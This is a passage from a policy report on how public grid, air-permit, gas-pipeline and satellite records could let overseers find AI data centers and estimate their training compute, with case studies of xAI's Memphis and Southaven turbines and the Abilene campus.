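In 2025, ERCOT also proposed NOGRR282, a ride-through rule for what it calls large electronic loads, mainly data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The rule would require them to stay connected during a brief dip in voltage instead of switching to backup power. ERCOT's stakeholders were still debating it at the start of 2026.

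PJM (2026) presented a similar draft proposal in September that uses NERC's thresholds of 50 MW and 100 kilovolts. A new data center that enters the study process on or after November 1, 2026, would have to demonstrate compliance before connecting. PJM sent ride-through provisions to FERC in November, citing the disturbance of July 22, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

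These rules are meant to keep the grid stable, but enforcing them would give grid companies a reason to install fast recorders at individual sites. These recorders can also collect data continuously if configured to do so.

### What an overseer could learn, and from whom

The registry entry would be short, and most of the evidence would be in the data that grid companies collect under the standards, the alert and their own connection rules.

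| Question | Registry entry | Grid companies' files |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site exist, and where? | A company has at least one qualifying site in the region | Site location and connection point |
| Who is behind it? | Owner and operator | The same, and perhaps a technical contact |
| How large is it? | At least 50 MW | Minimum and maximum draw, and the IT share |
| When was it powered? | After registration opens, a rough date at best | Test dates and the first live readings |
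| How much does it draw over time? | Nothing | Telemetry, for as long as the company keeps it |
| What is it computing? | Mainly computing of some kind | The use the customer declared |

NERC publishes the names of the companies on its registry, along with their functions and regions. If it does the same for the new categories, the public will have a list of companies that own or operate large computing sites. The list would probably include many shell companies, but a name is enough to start a search of deeds and corporate filings. But NERC registers companies rather than buildings, so a developer with six campuses in one region might appear only once.

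The public would not have access to the files behind the list. NERC's rules protect confidential business information and sensitive grid details, and they would cover anything a data center submitted under the new standards. Planners and control room operators would see the data because they need it for their work, and FERC and NERC could request it in an investigation. A government office for AI oversight has no access under these rules and would need its own legal power to get the files.

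Utilities supply the entries in PJM's Large Load Registry, FOX 32 Chicago reported, so an overseer with access to both that registry and NERC's could check one against the other. A 200 MW computing site that appeared in PJM's registry but had no matching company in NERC's would be worth asking about.

A developer could avoid NERC's registry by building a 49 MW site, or by connecting a somewhat larger one at 69 kilovolts. Scher and Thiergart's twenty hypothetical 6 MW clusters would also stay off the registry, and nobody would have to describe them to a planner as computational loads.

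A site with no grid connection would also escape, because NERC's definition covers only sites supplied through equipment connected to the bulk power system. A campus that generates most of its own power is a harder case. If the sample site took 40 MW from the grid and 160 MW from its own turbines, its connected load would be 200 MW, but less than 50 MW would come over the high-voltage line. The August wording could support counting either amount, and the shell company would have good reason to argue for the smaller one.

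## Air permits, turbine filings and gas contracts of self-powered sites

If the sample site ran entirely on gas turbines and had no grid connection, it would not appear in the interconnection queue, the utility's meter readings or NERC's registry. But burning gas pollutes the air, so the site would normally need an air permit, and the permit file can describe its power supply down to the model of each turbine. Pipeline records may also show how much gas it buys.

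### What a permit application contains

An application names the owner, the address and a contact person, then describes each machine that will burn fuel. It gives the heat input, which is the energy in the fuel, in millions of British thermal units (MMBtu). It also gives the site's potential to emit, the most pollution it could release in a year under its permit limits. Suppose the sample site's turbines use 9.5 MMBtu of gas to generate one megawatt-hour. The application might contain these entries:

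| Entry | Sample site |
|---|---|
| Number of units | 15 gas turbines of one named model |
| Rating | 16.5 MW each, 247.5 MW in total |
| Fuel | Pipeline natural gas |
| Heat input | Up to 157 MMBtu an hour for each turbine |
| Operating hours | All year, with a site-wide limit of 16.6 million MMBtu |
| Controls | Selective catalytic reduction, which turns most nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water |
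| Potential to emit | 77 tons of nitrogen oxides a year |

Thirteen of these fifteen turbines can supply the site's 200 MW. The other two are spares, because a site with no grid connection has no other backup when a turbine needs repairs. Adding up the ratings of all fifteen would overstate the site's demand by almost a quarter.

The fuel limit gives a better estimate. At 200 MW, the site burns 1,900 MMBtu of gas an hour, or about 45,600 a day and 16.6 million a year. An overseer can estimate the site's average output in megawatts by dividing the yearly figure by 8,760 hours and then by 9.5 MMBtu per megawatt-hour. The gas needed per megawatt-hour depends on the type of plant. A combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbines' exhaust heat to run a steam turbine, might need only 6.5 MMBtu, so the same gas would supply about 290 MW.

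Tons of pollution are a much weaker guide to a site's size. Nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog, often determine how an agency treats a gas turbine. At 0.0092 pounds of NOx per MMBtu, a rate that requires good controls, the sample site would release about 77 tons a year. At ten times that rate, it would release about 770. A 20 MW site with the higher rate would also release about 77 tons, so the tonnage alone can't distinguish it from the sample site with good controls.

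Carbon dioxide is an exception because ordinary pollution controls do not remove it. Natural gas releases about 117 pounds per MMBtu, so the sample site would emit about 970,000 tons a year at either NOx rate. The method also works on a real plant that xAI is building in Southaven, Mississippi. Oil & Gas Watch reports that the plant could generate up to 1,240 MW and emit over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. At 9.5 MMBtu per megawatt-hour, 6 million tons a year implies an average output of about 1,230 MW.

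### Minor, major and temporary sources

Air agencies classify a site as a major or minor source by its potential to emit. For turbines like these, the usual threshold is 250 tons a year of one pollutant, with lower thresholds in areas that already fail air-quality standards. A major source must install the best available controls and model its effect on the surrounding air, so its permit file is usually much longer. The 200 MW sample site would be a minor source at 77 tons a year with good controls, and a major source at 770 tons with the higher NOx rate. A 70 MW site with the higher rate would also be major, so the public might learn more about it than about the 200 MW site with good controls.

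The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed letting states issue minor-source permits without first notifying the public or taking comments. Boston 25 News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* reports that the agency expects to finalize the rule in 2027. An EPA spokesperson said that states should choose their own process, and that the rule would also cover laundromats and car repair shops. The change would matter little to a government office with access to the permit files, but a journalist in a state that dropped its notices might not know that a file exists.

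Some agencies have not required permits for temporary turbines. They treat a turbine on a trailer as a "nonroad engine," a legal category for movable machines, so the permit rules for fixed sources do not apply. xAI has relied on this exemption at two sites.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, trains its Grok chatbot at data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. The first, Colossus 1, opened in a former factory in July 2024, when the city's utility could supply only about 50 MW. Satellite images showed 16 gas turbines at the site that June and 34 the following February, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an annotated collection of permit and court documents. None had an air permit. Opponents put the peak at 35 turbines with a capacity of more than 420 MW, over eight times what the utility's first connection could supply.

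On July 2, 2025, the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 SMT-130s, a turbine model that xAI's consultant later rated at 16.5 MW. The permit holder is CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate with the same Texas mailing address. Potential NOx emissions under the permit are 87 tons a year, compared with opponents' estimate of 1,000 to 2,100 tons for the 35 turbines. That is a drop of more than 90 percent, while generating capacity fell by only about 40 percent, to 247.5 MW.

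IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI removed 20 of the 35 turbines and obtained permits for the remaining 15. The satellite counts don't quite fit this, because they show only seven SMT-130s in February 2025 and 11 on the day before the county issued the permit. Some of the permitted turbines probably arrived later. Anyone comparing a permit with photographs has to match the turbine models as well as the totals.

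The civil rights organization NAACP and a local group appealed the permit and challenged the county's view that temporary turbines of any size are nonroad engines. In December 2025, the county's air board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal as moot because xAI said it had removed the unpermitted turbines. The board did not rule on the nonroad-engine exemption.

### The plant at Southaven

By then, xAI was using unpermitted turbines to power its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. These turbines were about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, on land owned by a subsidiary, MZX Tech LLC. Someone who searched only Tennessee's air permits would not find Colossus 2's power plant.

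xAI had told Mississippi's environmental agency on July 25, 2025, that it planned to use portable turbines until it had a permit for a permanent plant. Whitlock (2025), in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines*, replied for the agency four days later that they needed no permit, on two conditions. Each turbine had to stay on a trailer, and xAI had to intend to keep it at the site for less than 12 months.

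The agency then asked for details, and xAI's consultant sent them by email. The NAACP's lawyers obtained the emails through public-records requests. Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) sets them beside photographs from the air:

| Date | Consultant's emails to the state | Seen from the air |
|---|---|---|
| August 18, 2025 | 3 turbines installed, 16 planned | |
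| September 10, 2025 | 18 planned | |
| October 31, 2025 | | 18 on site, at least 9 running |
| December 11, 2025 | 27 on site by December 18 | |
| February 9, 2026 | | At least 27 on site |

The counts agree, so the state apparently knew how many turbines there were, but the public had very little information. In February 2026, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *enSearch Online*, a public permit database, listed a draft permit for the permanent plant but no air permit or application for the 27 turbines already there.

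The emails are less consistent about the turbines' capacity. The consultant initially rated the first 18 turbines at a combined 400.5 MW but later gave figures that add up to at least 354 MW. The NAACP used the later ratings and put all 27 turbines at 495 MW or more. At the earlier ratings, they would total 566 MW.

None of these figures measures the power in use. On October 31, a thermal camera showed nine turbines running, with a combined rating of about 183 MW, less than half of the installed capacity. The camera could not show how hard they were running, or whether the other turbines were spares, broken or waiting for work to finish.

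The site had 46 turbines by May 2026 and 69 by July. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that xAI added turbines without telling the state beforehand, although its consultant had announced the nine December units a week ahead. The agency said that xAI had no duty to notify it. Capacity is hard to estimate from the count alone, because 69 turbines would total about 1,140 MW if all were SMT-130s and about 2,400 MW if all were rated at 35 MW, like the largest one in the emails.

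The state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines on March 10, 2026, as Mississippi Free Press reported, more than seven months after the first temporary turbines arrived. The NAACP and other groups have appealed that permit too. Supply problems then delayed the permanent turbines. An order of July 30 allows xAI to keep 13 of the temporary turbines past their original 12-month deadline, three of them for up to five extra months, and requires it to shut down the last of the 69 by July 14, 2027. So for much of 2026, turbines without permits supplied the power while the plant described in the permit was still under construction.

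### The lawsuit and the federal rules

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 for building and running the Southaven plant without permits. The NAACP is seeking pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The plaintiffs estimate in their complaint that the 27 turbines there in April could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. They put the figure for the larger plant above 5,000 tons, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

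The Justice Department asked in June to join the case and argued that it could end the suit because a federal agency enforces the Clean Air Act. It called the data center "a matter of paramount national security," according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the case.

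The judge rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss on October 30. She accepted that the state had told xAI its turbines were exempt, but held that the state's view did not bind the court. She found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan. She had yet to rule on a request for a preliminary injunction, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. Setty (2026) reported in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* that the government asked on November 30 for permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the case.

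If other courts agree with Brown, companies will find it harder to run large trailer-mounted turbines without a permit, and more of these machines should appear in public files before they start up. Federal rules could have the opposite effect. According to a fact sheet from EPA (2026), a rule of January 15, 2026, creates a category for temporary stationary turbines of up to 850 MMBtu an hour, which may stay in place for 24 months. At 9.5 MMBtu per megawatt-hour, that limit is about 89 MW, far larger than any model in the Southaven emails. *xAI Colossus Memphis* describes the rule as closing the nonroad loophole, but the rule is less definite than that.

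Mondaq reports that owners of temporary turbines can comply with the rule largely by keeping proof on site that the manufacturer certified each turbine to a NOx limit and that older units have passed a recent test. An outsider would not see those papers. The rule also excludes portable turbines that count as nonroad engines, but the law firm Clark Hill explains that this exclusion will take effect only if the EPA adopts engine standards for them. The agency may be moving toward this. *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026) reports that the EPA's air chief said in March that the agency was considering treating large generators at data centers as mobile sources.

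Permits could also come later in a project. In May, the EPA proposed to let developers of major sources pour foundations and put up non-polluting structures before they have an air permit, as National Law Review's *Environmental Protection Agency Proposes Flexibility for Pre-Permit Construction Under Clean Air Act* (2026) explains. Satellite images might then show the buildings before the permit was final.

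### Turbines and backup diesels in Texas

Texas updates a public file of air-permit registrations every Friday. *The Machine That Builds the Machine*, a newsletter article, describes using AI to search the file for data centers. One result was permit 177263 for Abilene DC 1 LLC, at the large AI campus in Abilene. The permit covers five 38 MW turbines and five 34.1 MW turbines, or about 360 MW in all.

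That is less than a third of the campus's planned power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates total facility power at 147 MW per building, or 1,176 MW for eight buildings. Epoch AI's figure of 618 MW for six of them is lower per building, probably because it counts only IT power. The grid has to supply the rest of the campus's power, so an overseer would also need the utility's file.

The newsletter's own examples do not support its claim that a permit always comes before a project's announcement. For Abilene, it gives the date the company was formed, not the date of the permit. The AI developer Poolside announced a campus in October 2025, and a related company filed for a permit in March 2026. That filing still helped identify the developer, because the company had "Poolside" in its name and the application listed a contact with a Poolside email address.

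Most data centers with a grid connection also need air permits, because they keep diesel generators for power failures. At the sample site, 80 generators of 2.5 MW each could carry the full load of 200 MW. Epoch AI notes that backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand but is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. States set their own thresholds for these permits, and some exempt emergency generators that run only a few hours a year.

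The number of generators is hard to interpret without their ratings. The newsletter found a permit for 120 diesel generators at Galaxy Digital's Helios campus in West Texas and inferred gigawatt-scale demand from the number. Large backup diesels are commonly rated at 2 to 3 MW each, so 120 of them would supply 240 to 360 MW. Galaxy's tenant CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had contracted for 526 MW there.

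A first permit can also understate the size of a campus that the developer plans to expand. Sierra Club's *EPA moves to eliminate public from process for data centers* (2026) describes a "small first, big later" strategy, in which developers ask for a few power sources and add more in later applications. It cites reporting that at least 38 Texas data centers have received minor permits since 2024, covering more than 2,100 backup diesel generators. An overseer would have to collect every permit for the site, including those in the names of related companies. But a later permit may replace equipment listed in an earlier one, so adding up the permits can count the same capacity twice.

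### Federal generator and emissions records

EIA collects records from power plants that have at least 1 MW of generating capacity and a grid connection. Form EIA-860 lists each generator's capacity, fuel and start date, and Form EIA-923 lists the plant's fuel use and output. EIA publishes most of this data by plant, unlike the answers to its new survey of data centers.

If the sample site kept even a 5 MW grid connection for emergencies, its turbines should therefore appear by name and location in EIA's public files. Neither form would cover them if the site had no connection.

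The EPA's Acid Rain Program can provide much finer data. It generally covers fossil-fuel units that serve a generator above 25 MW and produce electricity for sale. Their operators record hourly emissions, heat input and output, and the EPA publishes the results after each quarter. An overseer could tell from these figures when a self-powered site was running near full load, but not what it was computing.

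The sample site's 16.5 MW turbines would be too small for the program to cover. Larger turbines can now be exempt too, because EPA (2026) issued guidance in July that the program does not apply to power plants with no connection to a public grid. The permanent turbines at Southaven average about 30 MW, so their size alone would not exempt them.

A local permit may not require continuous monitoring either. *xAI Colossus Memphis* notes that the permit for the first Memphis site does not require it for NOx. Instead, the operator keeps a monthly record of emissions over the previous 12 months, which would hide most changes in the site's load.

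### Gas pipelines and supply contracts

Every quarter, interstate gas pipelines must publish a list of customers with firm contracts, which guarantee space in the pipeline. FERC sets no minimum contract size for inclusion. Each entry gives the customer's name, the contract dates and the maximum gas the customer may ship per day, usually in dekatherms (one dekatherm is one MMBtu). If the sample site had its own contract, its entry might show 45,600 dekatherms a day, which an outsider could convert to 200 MW. It might instead show 56,400, enough to run all 15 turbines.

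Interstate pipeline companies also post how much gas customers have scheduled at each delivery point each day, which may be the closest thing to a public daily meter reading for a self-powered site. If the sample site were the only customer at its delivery point and the posted amount were 34,200 dekatherms, the site's average draw that day would probably be about 150 MW. The scheduled amount can differ from the amount burned, but a week-long shutdown should be easy to see.

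However, the site may not be on the list. A local gas utility or a trading company often holds the pipeline contract and delivers gas to many customers, so the site's use is not listed separately. Pipelines that operate only within Texas generally do not have to publish the federal list. The list also omits customers with interruptible service, although relying on that service would be risky for a data center with no other source of power.

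Investor filings can fill some of these gaps. A publicly traded company must disclose material contracts, meaning those important enough to affect an investor's decision. There is no threshold in megawatts, so a deal to supply 200 MW could be material for a small turbine-rental company but routine for a large pipeline operator. Private companies usually have no such duty, and public companies can often redact sensitive terms.

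Financing contracts can be as useful as fuel contracts. In August 2025, about six months after the air-permit filing for the Helios campus, Galaxy Digital told investors about a $1.4 billion loan for the site. The borrower was Galaxy Helios I LLC, which had also registered the 120 diesel generators.

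## Estimating a site's computing capacity from its records

Utility files and air permits give a site's size in megawatts, but proposed limits on AI training are usually stated in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposed agreements whose limits for training one model range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The arithmetic for converting megawatts into operations is simple, but it relies on several assumptions that utilities cannot check.

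### From megawatts to operations

The conversion has three steps:

- IT load = facility power ÷ PUE
- Number of chips = IT load ÷ power per chip
- Operations = number of chips × speed × utilization × time

The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the power used by the rest of its server and by the network. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but about 1,300 watts is a reasonable figure with these included. Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. It is often around 40 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

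Suppose the sample site is full of H100s, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second:

- 200 MW ÷ 1.25 = 160 MW of IT load
- 160 MW ÷ 1.3 kW = about 123,000 chips
- 123,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 40 percent × 90 days = about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations

The calculation should start from the site's peak draw, because large AI data centers draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. Using the sample site's average of 150 MW would give about 92,000 chips, a quarter too few.

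### Which assumption matters most

The H100 is no longer the usual chip in new sites. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, each building on that campus has 103 MW of IT power. With 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a building, that is 2.06 kW per chip. At that rate, the sample site could power only about 78,000 of them, but each does about two and a half times as much computing as an H100.

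The table estimates the sample site's computing capacity by multiplying its 160 MW of IT load by the ratio of computing to power at several sites. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's speed. The last row uses Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, a projection for a Texas campus still under construction.

| Chips | H100-equivalents in 160 MW | Operations in 90 days |
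|---|---|---|
| H100 at 1.3 kW | 123,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Amazon's chips, as at New Carlisle, Indiana | 126,000 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Blackwell, as at Abilene | 198,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Future chips, as projected for Shackelford | 414,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

The choice of chip changes the result by a factor of more than three. A PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.25 would lower it by only 11 percent, and a utilization of 30 or 50 percent instead of 40 would lower or raise it by a quarter. The number format also matters. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and almost twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use. Assuming 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would nearly double the estimate in every row.

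The sample site would need about 235 days to reach a limit of 10²⁷ operations with H100s, 146 with Blackwell chips and 70 with the future ones. Its electricity bill could be the same in all three cases. Even ranking sites by power can put them in the wrong order for computing capacity. New Carlisle has the most IT power of any site in Epoch's database, at 1,037 MW, but it ranks third in computing capacity, behind Abilene, which has 824 MW of IT power.

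### How Epoch AI builds its database

Epoch AI's researchers rarely have a utility's records, so they estimate a site's power from other evidence. They find most sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases. Sometimes they find sites by accident, as when a search for a Meta campus in Ohio turned up sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. If they know only the county, they search satellite images of it. In Madison County, Mississippi, they spotted freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings on it by their resemblance to an Amazon data center in Indiana.

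Large cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation help distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Permits can also show the number of planned buildings, the generators' ratings and the owner's name. Free, low-resolution satellite images are good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters or better.

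The fans matter because almost all the electricity computers use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's cooling capacity to its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. It multiplies the capacity per unit by the number of units, then divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the IT power. It then multiplies the IT power by a PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for most others, to get the facility's total power.

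At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Few estimates will be that close. Epoch expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 160 MW, that is a range of 114 to 224 MW. The cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other evidence. Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so this comparison is a weaker test than one on new sites would be.

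Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Epoch's researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside.

Epoch usually has to infer which chips a site uses, too. It looks at which chips the owner was buying when the site opened and assumes they went into service three months after they were sold. This is probably the weakest step, since the choice of chip has a large effect on the estimate.

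Some errors are discovered only when someone with inside knowledge reports them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for Meta's Prometheus campus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert said that some of the buildings it had counted did not house AI chips. Outsiders can read Epoch's formulas and corrections, but they may struggle to reproduce its estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images.

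### The records of the Abilene campus

The Abilene campus has an unusually full public record. Crusoe developed its eight buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. A search of state files for those names could still miss some records. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) calls Building 2 part of "Project Ludicrous" and lists Abilene DC 1, LLC as its owner. It gives the building's area and cost, but doesn't give its power capacity or name an AI company.

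The draft *Federal Operating Permit* from TCEQ, the state's environmental agency, lists the site as the "Longhorn Data Center" and the permit holder as the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. Both files give the same Denver street address, which is enough to connect them.

**Chips.** The developer's announcements are hard to interpret. Crusoe (2024) said each building would be able to run up to 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing. In March 2025, the figure given was a maximum of 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" per building, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025). A GB200 is a board with two GPUs and an NVL72 is a system with 72 GPUs, so it is unclear whether the figure counts boards or systems. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* interprets the plan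 as 400,000 boards, or 800,000 GPUs, across the campus. Epoch counts 400,000 GPUs.

The power figures support Epoch's count. If a building with 103 MW of IT power held 100,000 GPUs, each would have 1.03 kW, less than the older H100 needs. Oracle's deliveries also support it. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's chief executives, as saying the company delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in its latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. Oracle therefore delivered about 200,000 in the six months to August 2026. On Epoch's timeline, four buildings opened between late May and September, and at 50,000 GPUs each they would also hold 200,000.

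Epoch put each building's total power at 147 MW, which it chose from six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Each building has an IT load of 103 MW, which implies a PUE (total power divided by IT power) of about 1.43. Oracle's 618 MW is the IT load of six buildings. Someone who mistook it for their total power and divided it by the PUE would underestimate the number of chips by 30 percent.

The generator records do not give either figure. The draft permit lists 62 backup generators, rated at about 170 MW in total. Even with the 360 MW of gas turbines, the combined capacity is less than half of what the eight buildings need.

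Crusoe has also applied to add more generating equipment. The state's public summary of the application lists emissions of 760 tons of nitrogen oxides a year but doesn't give the equipment's capacity in megawatts. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists 1,398 MW of new turbines, citing the full application. Together with the existing turbines, these would provide one and a half times the power the eight buildings need. Another tracker, Cleanview, lists about 1,180 MW in all. Some of the equipment could be for a 900 MW expansion next door, which OpenAI gave up and Microsoft has since taken over with Crusoe.

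It is also unclear how much the existing turbines run. The permit application describes them as "primary and backup power," according to Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*, but Crusoe told the news organization Floodlight that they would only provide backup power. If they run all the time, a utility's meter could miss up to 360 MW of the site's use.

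Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, published on April 17, 2026, put the campus's operating capacity at 0.6 GW of total facility power. It counted Buildings 3 and 4, which looked complete in a satellite image from March. On April 22, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power was operating, enough for two buildings. Epoch halved its figure to 0.3 GW. A corrected copy of the report has the new figure but still describes four buildings as operational.

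Access to the utility's meter would have settled the matter, as long as the on-site turbines were off or had their own meters. The state building filing was surprisingly useful. A year in advance, it gave December 24, 2025, as the completion date for Building 2, and the building looked finished in a satellite image from mid-January.

### How much of the world's AI computing Epoch has found

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) reported that the sites in Epoch's database held 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch estimated on December 3 that the sites held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Its database page lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power.

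The two percentages may measure slightly different things. Epoch's sales data put the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the "20.2 million chips" are probably H100-equivalents too. The newer percentage, however, is a share of the capacity in use. Epoch has also added sites, and existing ones have grown. Abilene went from about 255,000 H100-equivalents in March to an estimated 1,019,000 in November.

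The other 54 percent is not necessarily hidden. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, so it misses many below 100 MW, and it mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, even without knowing which buildings they were in. They expect further work to leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s could fill eight campuses the size of the sample site.

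### Sites of 10 MW and below

A 200 MW campus is hard to mistake for an ordinary business, but smaller sites have much more company. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, allowing about 1 kW per H100-equivalent:

| Steady load | H100-equivalents | Customers with similar loads | Visible cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a small building |
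| 1 MW | 1,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses | Air-cooled chillers, common on mid-size offices and hotels |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

At 10 MW, a power draw that stays level day and night rules out most shops and offices, but not cryptocurrency mines. The EIA has identified 137 of these in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. At 1 MW, the overseer would have to search among somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide, as well as hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 MW, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and neither its power draw nor its appearance sets it apart.

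Satellite images become less useful at about the same size. In a study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single study based on open sources, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also recommend combining images with power data, because a data center inside an ordinary-looking warehouse might go unnoticed in an image but have an electricity bill that is very unusual for a warehouse.

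Small sites matter under the stricter proposals. A 1 MW site with 1,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent utilization could do 10²⁴ operations, the lowest of the four limits, in about 29 days. It would need about 79 years to reach 10²⁷. Whether electricity records can support a limit on training therefore depends heavily on how high the limit is.

### Why capacity is not evidence of a training run

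The sample site could perform 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if every chip worked on training, but many sites also run finished models (inference). Converge Digest's *Crusoe Energizes Abilene Data Center Online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 Racks* reported that early training and inference work were already under way at Abilene.

A high utilization figure from the operator would not establish how much computing the chips did or whether they were training a model. Oracle reported "GPU utilization" of 97.9 percent across its cloud business but did not define the term in its published remarks. The figure may be the share of chips that customers have rented, or the share that are busy at all. A chip can be busy all day and still achieve only 40 percent of its top speed, and it may be answering customers' questions rather than training a model.

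A site's capacity also need not match the size of a training run. The sample site could use its 90 days for ten runs of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations each, all below a limit of 10²⁶. A single run could also be split across several sites. Oracle (2025) says that the network design it uses at Abilene can connect GPUs across multiple data centers. The records do not always identify a site's user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user of that site but marks the entry "speculative."

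The evidence of a major training run at Abilene comes from Oracle's Magouyrk, who told investors in September that OpenAI had trained its model GPT-6 Astra there. He did not say how many of the chips the run used, or for how long.

Capacity estimates can, however, give an upper limit for the computation in such a run. If every chip at Abilene had trained only that model from late September 2025, when Building 1 was fully operational, until Magouyrk spoke on September 10, the total would be about 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations. This estimate assumes Epoch's opening dates, 40 percent utilization and the H100's 16-bit speed. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly double the total. If OpenAI claimed to have used 10²⁸ operations at Abilene alone by that date, an overseer would have good reason to doubt either the claim or Epoch's timeline.

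## Legal powers to compel electricity data

Epoch AI could not demand meter readings from the Abilene campus, so it had to wait for a post by Oracle to correct its estimate for the site. Several American agencies could have demanded the readings, but legislators gave them that power for other jobs, such as setting electricity prices or preventing blackouts. An agency that wants the sample site's readings needs a reason connected to its own job, and it may not be free to share what it learns. "AI regulator" here means a hypothetical government body that oversees AI training and has no power of its own to demand electricity records.

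### State utility commissions

The state commission is the obvious place to start because it regulates the utility that serves the site. State law usually lets a commission inspect a utility's records, order it to answer questions and fine it for refusing. In Texas, the maximum fine is generally $25,000 per violation per day.

Federal law also lets a state commission examine the contracts and records of a utility it regulates, "wherever located." This power comes from Section 201(g) of the Federal Power Act, in the U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*. The commission must issue a written order and must need the records for its work on electric service. If the utility refuses, a federal court can enforce the order. Another provision of the U.S. Code covers the utility's parent company and affiliates, but only for records relevant to the utility's costs.

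A commission that uses section 201(g) may not publicly disclose trade secrets or sensitive commercial information. But it can probably give the readings to an AI regulator that keeps them secret, unless state law forbids it.

City-owned utilities and cooperatives are a gap in many states, because the commission does not regulate them. xAI's first Memphis data center gets its grid power from a city-owned utility. A campus that generates all its own power is another gap, because there is no utility to ask. But some states treat a landlord that generates electricity and sells it to a tenant as a utility. In those states, the sample site's shell company could come under the commission's authority if it charged the AI developer for power from its turbines.

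### FERC and the federal-state line

Section 201 also gives FERC jurisdiction over sales to buyers that will resell the power and leaves sales to final customers to the states. The sample site's bill and the meter readings behind it are therefore normally under state jurisdiction.

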